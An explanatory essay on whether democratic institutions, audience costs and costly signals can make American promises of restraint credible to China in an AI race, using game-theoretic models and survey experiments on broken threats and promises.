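# Domestic politics and credible promises of restraint in an AI arms race

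## What restraint in an AI race means and when a promise is credible

An AI arms race is a competition between states to build and use artificial intelligence before their rivals do, because they believe the leader will gain military and political power over everyone else. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China. Both have reasons to want limits, since haste makes accidents more likely and a state that expects to lose may consider attacking before that happens. Either could promise to hold back, but the promise helps only if the other government believes it. Political scientists have long argued that democracies make more believable promises than authoritarian states, because voters, legislatures and courts can hold leaders to their word, but it is much less clear that this advantage carries over to AI.

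It is hard to say exactly what the two countries are racing towards. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, share no single definition of a race, though several describe a competition for an AI-enabled weapon that nobody has yet specified. The usual goal is advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), powerful AI or superintelligence, and the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The fear behind the race is that advanced AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but expect foreign governments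 to worry about it.

In late 2026 the United States leads China in AI by about half a year. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current gap at six to seven months and says the top American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese labs. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap in hacking, which has obvious military uses, for China's GLM-5.3, the best at hacking of the models that anyone can download. The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of nine months, as Washington tightens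 the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies make their models harder to copy. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that the White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". The two governments did agree in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety warnings, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

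### Three different promises

Restraint means that a state chooses not to build AI capabilities it could build, not to deploy them militarily, or not to exploit them. Public debate often treats these as the same promise, although a government can keep one while breaking another.

A promise not to build is either a cap on the size or speed of AI development or a pause. A state that fully honours a cap on training new models could still break a promise about military use by putting the models it already owns in charge of armed drones.

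The human-control understanding of November 2026 concerns how AI is used in military operations, so both countries could honour it fully and still build AI as fast as they can. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that American labs needed to keep their lead.

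Patell and Guest are concerned with a promise not to exploit a lead. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and restraint as deciding not to trample even when it would be easy. The promise applies once the state making it has built the technology and won. A state could therefore break a cap in secret, take the lead, and still keep this promise by leaving its rivals alone. If human officers approved every step of an AI-designed cyber-attack that crippled a rival, the attack would respect human control but still be trampling. The boundaries are less clear when a state has powerful AI but provably never turns it into strategic capabilities. Patell and Guest admit that whether such a state has declined to acquire the advantage or declined to use it is partly a matter of definition.

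The promises are also tested at different times. A rival can watch for breaches of a cap during the race and speed up in response. But it learns whether the leader will exploit a lead only after the lead exists, when it may be too late to respond.

Some proposals for slowing down make this worse from Beijing's point of view. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could probably slow down alone without losing its lead, partly because Chinese labs would then have fewer American advances to learn from. Even if that is right, a slowdown designed to preserve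 a lead gives China no assurance about what the United States will do with it.

### Present intentions and future incentives

A commitment is a pledge to do or not do something in the future. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible if adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. In game theory, adversaries have reason to believe even a sincere promise only if, when the time comes, keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible.

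An assurance is a promise not to harm or exploit another state. It is believable if the other side thinks the speaker will hold back, whereas a threat is believable if the other side thinks the speaker will act. Much of the theory was developed for threats. In James Fearon's 1997 account, leaders bind themselves by ensuring that they would suffer for backing down from a conflict. Patell and Guest have to reverse the model so that leaders would suffer for attacking.

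A rival can doubt an assurance for two reasons. The first is an information problem, in which the rival doesn't know what the other government wants. Evidence such as years of consistent conduct, or the appointment of officials with a record of caution about force, can in principle solve this. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but one will later have reason to break it. Even if Chinese intelligence could read every mind in Washington and found no wish to dominate anyone, Beijing would still have to ask what a US government would do in five years with a power that no government has held before. Robert Powell, whose work on bargaining and war Patell and Guest cite, showed that a shift in power can produce conflict even between states that know everything about each other.

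Patell and Guest divide the commitment problem for AI into two parts. A "power shift" makes today's penalties small compared with future gains. A sum that would hurt a country now may be trivial once advanced AI has transformed its economy. A "type shift" changes the promiser, because new people take office and the same people may want different things once domination is within reach.

### Four kinds of costly signal

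Private diplomatic assurances cost nothing to give, so a government planning to break its word will give them as readily as an honest one. States therefore try to make their assurances credible by taking on costs. The standard list, from the political scientist Kai Quek, has four kinds of cost, which differ in when the state incurs them and whether its later conduct changes their size.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | An AI example |
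|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building facilities for testing and evaluation |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Years of accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the state recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Placing AI chips in a country that could seize them |

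The first three examples come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it fails to follow through. That definition fits tying hands better than sunk costs, which a state bears whatever it does next, and the distinction matters for promises of restraint.

Suppose an aggressive government expects to gain G by exploiting its lead and nothing by holding back. If it has already spent S on testing facilities, exploiting the lead leaves it with G − S and holding back leaves it with −S. The difference is still G, so the spending does not affect the choice. Installment costs do not affect it either, for the same reason. If the government will instead lose C by breaking its promise, exploiting the lead leaves it with G − C, and it holds back only when C is larger than G.

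Sunk costs can still be informative if peaceful states are willing to spend more than aggressive ones. Patell and Guest argue that here aggressive states are willing to spend more. Any state on its way to a decisive advantage wants to avoid a preventive war, which a rival starts to stop power from shifting against it. An aggressive state wants to avoid one even more, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later, so it will match whatever a peaceful state spends.

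That leaves tying hands and reducible costs. The chip example in the table comes from Patell and Guest. The United States would house many chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. This deposit serves as C and does not depend on voters caring about a broken promise. But it would have to be enormous, and a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force.

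A state could also try to make breaking its promise impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version is an AI system that reliably refuses to help with trampling, whoever asks. Developers cannot yet build such a system with confidence. A rival would also need to be sure that the state had no other, secret system.

### The claim about democracies

In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, conjectured that states would find it easier to cooperate on transformative AI under six conditions:

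- both see a strong interest in an agreement
- they otherwise trust each other
- they agree on what compliance consists of
- each can verify it easily, publicly and quickly
- neither risks much if the other cheats
- the temptation to cheat is low in other respects

He thought AI looked worse than other fields on the last four conditions. He was more hopeful about the first two, partly because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative for an arms race. That judgement has held up poorly. The list is still useful, though none of its conditions concerns how the parties govern themselves.

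The comparative claim holds that a promise of restraint is more credible when a democracy makes it. Its supporters argue that voters may punish a leader who publicly breaks a promise, a political penalty known as an audience cost. Institutions such as legislatures and courts may also act as veto players, people or bodies whose consent is needed to change a policy. Finally, leaders who must answer for their choices may be less willing to risk other people's lives and money.

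Patell and Guest see some use for all three in the United States but put little weight on any one alone. They doubt that Americans would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the country. They think it would help to give Congress a stronger say over the use of force and to appoint officials with a record of restraint. But elections can still cause a type shift, because they let voters remove a president who breaks a promise but also bring in successors who never made it.

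The credibility of a particular promise depends on who could stop or punish the person breaking it, which also varies among democracies and among autocracies. A prime minister with a secure parliamentary majority can reverse a policy that an American president could not change without Congress. But the president may face hardly any check on a different decision. US presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without asking Congress first. Some autocratic rulers can be removed by senior members of their party, while others have no serious rivals left. China since Mao has moved from something like the first situation towards the second.

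The main rival view is that domestic politics matters little once the shift in power is large enough. Suppose the comparative claim is true, and C, the penalty for breaking the promise, is higher for a democratic leader than for an autocrat. The type of government still decides the outcome only when G falls between the two leaders' penalties. If G is smaller than both, either leader will keep the promise, and if it is larger than both, neither will. A decisive strategic advantage could put G far above any penalty that voters or a legislature can impose.

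Scholars disagree about how large G would be. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons, so even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the same volume, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, and a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could start a war. Uncertainty can also favour restraint, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against others. Patell and Guest argue that in such conditions a promise need only lower the rival's fear enough to make a preventive war look like the worse option, and keep doing so until the balance of power changes again. Domestic penalties too weak to bind a government with overwhelming power might still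 achieve this.

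## Why promises fail when power is shifting

How strong a penalty has to be depends on why the two countries are racing. Each might race even if it were certain the other was holding back, because winning is worth so much. Or each might prefer that nobody raced, and race only because it expects the other to. Game theorists call the first situation a prisoner's dilemma and the second a trust dilemma, and a promise serves a different purpose in each.

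### Racing for advantage and racing from fear

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, presents a model that can produce either situation. Two identical countries each choose a normal pace of AI development or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into limiting risks. One of them will build AGI. The winner receives A, and the loser receives a smaller amount, B, since it can still benefit by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

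If a country accelerates while its rival is cautious, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, so on average it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the country should accelerate, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the country should stay cautious as long as its rival does. But once the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so it should accelerate too.

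For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be a quarter, so the gain from accelerating alone is 2. The table shows the results when c is 1 and when c is 3. Its last column gives the payoffs that *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses for a race to superintelligence.

| | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Trust dilemma (c = 3) | Race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each | 10 each |
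| Only one races | Racer 7, other 3 | Racer 5, other 1 | Racer 2, other 0 |
| Both race | 5 each | 3 each | 1 each |

When c is 1, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 5, although both would get 6 if they were cautious. Each still has an even chance of winning, so the extra risk does not improve their odds. When c is 3, joint caution is stable because a country that raced alone would drop from 6 to 5. Joint racing is also stable because a country that slowed down alone would drop from 3 to 1.

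Katzke and Futerman arrive at a trust dilemma by accepting two assumptions of people who want to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, rivals have a reason to attack before the project is complete. A system that could defeat any army would also be a disaster if its developers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overpower the institutions of their own country. Because of these risks, winning alone is worth only 2 in their example.

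A government can still race in such a world. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as a loss of control, so it goes ahead. If it put the chance of China building one below 10%, it would stop.

The amount of trust states need varies widely. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In the RAND model, the confidence required is the gain from accelerating alone divided by c, which is two-thirds when c is 3. If that ratio exceeds one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence is enough.

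A trust dilemma requires only reassurance. Each side needs evidence, such as inspection results, that the other is holding back, but the payoffs don't have to change. A prisoner's dilemma requires a commitment that makes racing less rewarding. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could do this when states believe their survival is at stake. If they are right about that but wrong about the payoffs, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma, promises of restraint are close to hopeless.

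Two states in a trust dilemma can reassure each other by talking only if each knows the other's payoffs. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), calls this dilemma a stag hunt and thought it far-fetched that states would fail to solve it if coordination were their only problem, since they could simply talk. But in the prisoner's dilemma above, a government gets its best result, 7, when it races and its rival does not, so it has an incentive to claim that it wants joint restraint.

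Nobody has measured these payoffs, and the disagreement is largely about the size of c. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a single round between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes each made the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root added the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which accumulate as the technology advances. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails in case the United States loses its lead, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better. But the two governments probably would not have agreed on a channel for safety warnings if they thought c was zero.

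People can often cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because they can punish a cheat in the next round. Abraham and colleagues test this in a second version of their model, in which the countries choose a pace in every round and AGI may arrive in any of them. If one country accelerates, the other accelerates in every later round. This threat works when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and joint caution leaves the countries better off than joint racing in the meantime. When AGI is almost certain to arrive in the next round, the threat has little effect, and the choice again depends on whether the gain from accelerating exceeds c. The model keeps the chance of arrival fixed, but if that chance rises as the technology improves, cooperation will weaken as AGI gets closer.

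Fearon describes a harsher case, in which two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of punishment cannot restrain them, because the victim would be dead and unable to carry it out. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would be in much the same position.

The RAND model also takes B, the loser's share, as given, but in practice B depends partly on what the winner does with its lead. If the winner could credibly promise to leave the loser with 7 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 2 to 0.75, and with c at 1 the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. A credible promise not to exploit a lead would therefore also make it easier to agree to slow down. But the winner would have to keep this promise after it had become much stronger.

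### Why a rising state's word is worth little

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that rational states sometimes fail to reach one partly because of the commitment problem, which arises because no authority above states can enforce a bargain that one side will later want to break.

A shift in power creates exactly this situation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes how it leads to war:

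1. The declining state is still strong, so it can expect to gain a good deal by fighting now.
2. To prevent this, the rising state must offer it at least as much as it could expect from a war.
3. What the rising state can hand over today may not be enough, so it has to promise more for later.
4. By then it will be stronger and will want to take back what it promised.
5. The declining state foresees this and fights while it still can.

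In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger. This can happen even when neither side is set on conquest and the declining state doesn't expect an invasion.

American companies are ahead in AI, so the United States is the state whose power might suddenly jump, although most writing about the two countries treats China as the rising state. Washington would then have to promise restraint, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. If Chinese labs overtook the American ones, the roles would be reversed.

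An example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and a benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit this year. The whole stream of benefits is then worth 10, and a war would permanently settle who receives it. The rising state would have a 0.4 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.8 chance from next year on. The declining state would lose 3 from the fighting itself.

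| The declining state's option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.6 × 10 − 3 | 3 |
| Wait, with no promise it can believe | 1 + 0 | 1 at most |
| Fight after the shift, valued at that time | 0.2 × 10 − 3 | −1 |
| Wait, with a promise of 2/9 a year that the rising state keeps | 1 + 9 × 2/9 | 3 |

If the declining state waits, the rising state can give it everything this year, which is worth 1. After the shift, the declining state would do worse by fighting than by accepting nothing, so the rising state can keep everything. Fighting now is worth 3 and waiting is worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks.

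Yet there is a bargain that would keep the peace. An income of 1 a year starting next year is worth 9 today, so a promise of 2/9 a year is worth 2. With the 1 from this year, the declining state would get 3, as much as it expects from war. The rising state would keep the rest, worth 7 to it today, whereas fighting now would bring it at most 4, so its offer would be sincere.

A year later, the rising state can stop its payments without fear of war. Those it still owes are worth 2/9 ÷ 0.1, or about 2.2. Assuming the state's leader values its gains in full, the promise is credible only if the leader would lose at least 2.2 by breaking it. In this example, domestic politics would have to impose that loss, which is more than a fifth of the value of everything in dispute.

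A smaller penalty might not prevent an attack. If the leader's penalty for breaking the promise were 1, the rising state could credibly promise only 0.1 a year. Waiting would then be worth 1.9 to the declining state, which would still attack. The penalty also has to last, because the remaining payments are worth 2.2 in every later year too. If voters would punish a broken promise in the first year but lose interest by the fifth, the penalty would not work.

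The example follows Fearon in letting the rising state set the terms every year, but war can follow even when the declining state makes the offers, as it does in Powell's version. The rising state won't accept less than it could win by fighting, and its prospects in a war improve every time its power grows. Powell finds that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is the total benefits minus what each side could secure on its own.

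The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning went from 0.40 to 0.47, 0.55, 0.64 and then 0.80 over four years, instead of jumping in one. Because the declining state could still fight, the rising state would have to hand over nearly everything for the first three years and 0.6 in the fourth. The declining state would never do better by attacking, so no promise about later years would be necessary. This is a strong argument for slowing down, provided that the rival would notice a return to the faster pace in time to respond.

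Fearon adds that a rising state can benefit from giving away some sources of its new strength, because this makes an attack less attractive. In the example, the declining state would have no reason to fight if its rival's chance of winning rose only to 0.47 and stayed there. With AI, this might mean sharing chips or models, which is the opposite of current US policy.

Analysts disagree about whether the danger is serious for AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest point out that expert judgements vary dramatically, with Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors seeing a high probability of preventive conflict and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors a low one.

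### Growing gains and changing leaders

The worked example assumes the stake is worth the same every year, so it leaves out part of what Patell and Guest call the power shift. If AI made both the stake and the damage from a war over it ten times as large from next year, taking back 2/9 of the stake would be worth 22, and a penalty of 2.2 would be too small to deter anyone from doing so.

Some penalties for breaking a promise would also shrink as power shifted. States normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, which works only while the offender needs something from them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need anything from them. Its past conduct would also be a poor guide to how it would use that advantage, because other states could still push back at the time.

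A leader is less tempted to exploit a lead when the best peaceful alternative is nearly as good, and a country with advanced AI might do extremely well in peace. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could simply outgrow its rivals, and that it would lose a good deal by ruling as a tyrant instead. They still think this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible on its own.

Even a penalty of the right size works only on leaders who care about it, which is where the type shift comes in. In Patell and Guest's model, a government that is restrained today may have turned aggressive by the time it holds the advantage. Its rival refrains from preventive war only if

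chance of turning aggressive ≤ cost of preventive war ÷ loss from exploitation.

If exploitation would be ten times as bad for the rival as war, the rival will accept up to a 10% chance of exploitation rather than go to war. Three changes of government that each carry a 5% risk of exploitation have a combined risk of about 14%, which is above that limit. Keeping the same people in office would not remove the risk, since no official has a record of handling that much power.

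Doubts about future leaders also force the rising state to promise more, which makes the promise more tempting to break. In the worked example, a promise of 2/9 a year gives the declining state exactly what it could expect from war, so it is enough only if the declining state is certain the promise will be kept. If the declining state sees a 50% chance that the next government will ignore any penalty, the rising state has to promise 4/9 a year to compensate. Breaking this larger promise would gain it 4.4, so the penalty has to double even for leaders who do care about it.

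### Why spending cannot prove good intentions

A restrained government would like to prove its restraint. A government that makes a threat can often prove it is serious by doing something risky. Fearon explains that mobilising troops is informative because a state that is willing to fight is less afraid of the risk than one that is bluffing.

Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state has more reason than a restrained one to pay for a signal of restraint. Suppose a preventive war would leave the leading state 3 worse off than peace, and an aggressive government would gain 2.2 by exploiting its lead. Avoiding the war is then worth 3 to a restrained government and 5.2 to an aggressive one. If the rival demands a sunk cost as proof of good intentions, both kinds of government will pay a price below 3, and neither will pay one above 5.2. Between 3 and 5.2, only the aggressive government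 will pay, so the spending would be evidence of bad intentions.

Patell and Guest do think sunk costs can help indirectly, because the public may be angrier about a broken promise if the government spent a lot of money on it. In that case, the public's anger restrains the leader, and the spending only adds to the anger.

In Patell and Guest's basic model, a penalty for breaking the promise also fails to separate the two kinds of government, but both make the promise and keep it if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation. The rival therefore never learns which kind it faces. Telling them apart would require a penalty at least as large as the gain and the cost of war combined, and an aggressive government so afraid of leaving its lead unused that it would rather fight a war now. Voters and legislatures can therefore make a promise credible without showing that the current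 leader is trustworthy, as long as they could penalize an untrustworthy one for breaking it.

### When the rival is unsure

In the examples so far, the rival is certain of what is coming. If it had the doubts that Patell and Guest expect, a promise would not need to be as convincing. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one if it is, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against China. Together these make a 15% chance of disaster. If Beijing would risk war to avoid any chance above 10%, an American promise only has to lower its estimate that the United States would use the advantage from a half to a third.

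A rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary. In the worked example, suppose the rising state will take everything after the shift, but the declining state expects to catch up and receive an equal share again. If the declining state expects to go without its share for no more than seven years, waiting is better than fighting, and it would hold back even without a promise. But the rising state might use those years to make its advantage permanent. A promise covering only that period could help, and it is much less to ask of a government than restraint forever.

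Some assurances could add to the fear they are supposed to reduce. Patell and Guest consider new limits on the secret Pentagon programmes that would probably house AI-designed weapons, and warn that announcing them could suggest that such weapons are on the way. Suppose the announcement lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States would use an advantage from a half to a third, but raised its estimate of the chance that the United States would gain one from 60% to 90%. Beijing would still put the overall risk at 30%, so the promise would have achieved nothing.

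Beijing's doubts may also fade as AI improves. If Beijing came to see a 90% chance that a decisive advantage was possible and a 90% chance that the United States would gain one, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of the United States using that advantage was less than about one in eight.

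## Whether voters punish leaders who break a promise of restraint

Beijing might be less afraid of an American lead if it expected voters to punish a president who broke a promise of restraint. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) originally developed the theory behind this hope to explain threats. Suppose a leader would lose 4 by fighting and 2 by conceding. The leader will concede, so any threat to fight is a bluff. If a public threat adds an audience cost of 3 to conceding, the leader would lose 5 by conceding and will fight instead. A rival who understands this has a reason to take the threat seriously.

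In Fearon's full model, two leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. Backing down hurts a leader more the longer the confrontation lasts. Once the crisis has begun, the visible balance of military power and interests has no direct effect on who gives way. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

Fearon expected democracies to have stronger audiences, since their citizens can vote a leader out. (Autocrats can face audience costs too, *Autocratic Audience Costs* argues, if powerful people at home can punish them.) He concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly. This might ease the security dilemma between them, in which each state's precautions look to the other like preparations for an attack. But he was writing about pairs of democracies, and only one of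 the rivals in the AI race is a democracy.

For a promise of restraint, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. The leader makes the promise in public.
2. Citizens find out if the leader breaks it.
3. They disapprove.
4. They can remove the leader or make the leader pay in some other way.
5. The rival government knows all this.

Voters may struggle to tell whether a leader has broken a promise of restraint on AI. The human-control understanding does not appear in any written statement, so it would be hard to say what counts as a breach. Voters also need a way to find out about a breach. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, because without it the public has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy is going. The United States has a free press, but reporters may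 not hear about a covert cyber-attack or a weapon that an AI system designed inside a classified programme. An operation that disarmed China would be impossible to hide, but voters would learn of it only after the promise had failed.

### How voters react to empty threats

Most of the evidence that citizens disapprove of leaders who break their word comes from experiments on threats. In the best known, which Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others the president threatened to step in and then did nothing. Tomz also varied the invader's political system, motives and strength, and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on any single detail. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which adapted the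 experiment, reports that in Tomz's experiment the empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 points, and that 72% of his respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's inconsistency.

The basic result has held up well. In early 2023, political scientists repeated the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. Leaders who made empty threats lost support in all seven, although the average effect was about half the original size.

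How the penalty affects a leader's decision is less clear. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out that Tomz did not compare the approval a leader loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down will still back down if going to war would lose 20. Trager and Vavreck therefore measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. A promise of restraint raises the same problem, because voters may dislike a broken promise but dislike a missed opportunity more.

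The 16 points may not all reflect punishment for inconsistency, either. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that some people punish leaders for getting involved in a conflict at all, which they called a belligerence cost. In Tomz's experiment, the president who stayed out never made a threat, so some respondents may have objected to the other president's threat rather than to his retreat.

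Leaders can also justify backing down by citing new information. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this excuse in 2012. Levy and colleagues report that 39% of respondents in that study approved of a president who used it, compared with 33% for one who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the excuse removed the penalty for backing down. When Levy and colleagues tested the same excuse themselves, the president who used it had an approval rating 14 points higher than the one who never got involved, a statistically significant difference.

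### Whether adversaries take any notice

Audience costs can reassure or frighten a rival only if the rival expects them. One of Fearon's motivating examples was John F. Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba in 1962. Kennedy's public demand should have shown Nikita Khrushchev that the president could not easily retreat, but the historical record does not fit this well. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found little sign that Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously, and Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, who judged from Khrushchev's behaviour that he did not understand Kennedy's audience costs.

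Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs in them, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*. Snyder and Borghard found hardly any in crises since 1945. They argued that leaders think it unwise to make threats they can't back out of, and that voters care more about policy than about a leader's consistency. They also argued that voters who want their country to stand firm will want that whether or not the president has made a threat, and that authoritarian governments don't see democratic politics the way the theory assumes. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public was already hawkish before any threat.

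In 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser tested the claim about democracies on a larger set of cases. They found that military threats from democracies were no more successful than threats from other states, and that the data sets behind earlier, more favourable results contained few real threats.

Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to see in the historical record. If a democracy's threats are believable, its opponents should give in before a dispute becomes a crisis, and leaders who would face heavy punishment at home for bluffing should avoid it. The crises that do occur would then be the ones in which audience costs mattered least. This reasonably explains the missing evidence, and Takei and colleagues accept it as a reason to prefer experiments, but it doesn't make the missing evidence support the theory.

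*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates each country's audience costs using a model of how disputes start and escalate. A free press, the rules for removing a leader and old rivalries all affect the estimates, even after accounting for the type of government. Higher audience costs make a country more likely to start disputes, because it can commit itself to standing firm and expects its opponent to back down. They also discourage other countries from starting disputes with it, and the overall effect is more peace.

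Audience costs give leaders a reason to keep any public commitment, not only a promise of restraint. A president who has promised voters that America will win the AI race could face an audience cost for slowing down.

Takei and colleagues tested whether people in a threatened country expect the other side's leader to suffer for bluffing. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a scenario set in 2035. Some respondents read that the leader of "Country A" threatens to remove an American military base from a neighbouring country by force, then does nothing when Washington insists on keeping it. Others read about a leader who made no threat. The researchers then asked respondents how the people of Country A would judge their leader.

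The Americans expected the empty threat to lower the leader's approval at home by 28.6 points, so they understood that audience costs exist. But they expected a similar drop whether Country A was a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0 points), and the difference could easily be chance. The threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely by similar amounts, 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 points for the dictatorship.

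This is a problem for the comparative claim about democracies. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they will not find an American promise more believable just because Americans vote. But ordinary Americans are a poor proxy for the Chinese leadership, which studies Washington closely and may see differences that survey respondents miss. Chinese leaders may also share Khrushchev's apparent indifference to American politics, in which case audience costs would reassure them even less.

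### Breaking a promise to stay out

A leader breaks a promise of restraint by acting, whereas in the usual experiment the leader breaks a promise by failing to act. Political scientists long neglected this case, despite some famous examples. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, and less than four months later he authorised an attack in Virginia. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then led the country into it.

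Levy and colleagues reasoned that if voters care about consistency, they should punish this kind of reversal too. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online, a group that was younger, more male and better educated than the country as a whole. Everyone read about one country invading another. The president either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops, and then kept to that position or reversed it. Some who read about a reversal also learned that the president had new information that justified it. The table shows the share who approved of how the president handled the situation.

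| What the president did | No explanation | Cited new information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops and sent them | 53% | not tested |
| Threatened to send troops, then stayed out | 29% | 65% |

Levy and colleagues measured the penalty for a broken promise by comparing the two presidents who sent troops. The one who had promised to stay out did 12 points worse (41% against 53%). Since both sent troops, the gap reflects the broken promise rather than a dislike of war. The equivalent penalty for an empty threat was 22 points.

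Once a president has made a promise, breaking it lowers approval by 10 points in the table, from 51% to 41%. If the president can cite new information, approval is 51% either way, so concern for approval no longer gives the president a reason to keep the promise.

Levy and colleagues offer two explanations for why voters treated the broken promise more gently than the empty threat. First, respondents who were given no reason for the reversal were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had received new information when the president broke a promise to stay out than when the president backed down from a threat to send troops. Second, the promise was less specific than the threat. "If the attack continues, we will send troops" makes clear when to expect action, but many people may have heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". This suggests that a promise never to use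 AI to disable another country's nuclear forces would give voters something definite to check, unlike a general promise to respect other countries.

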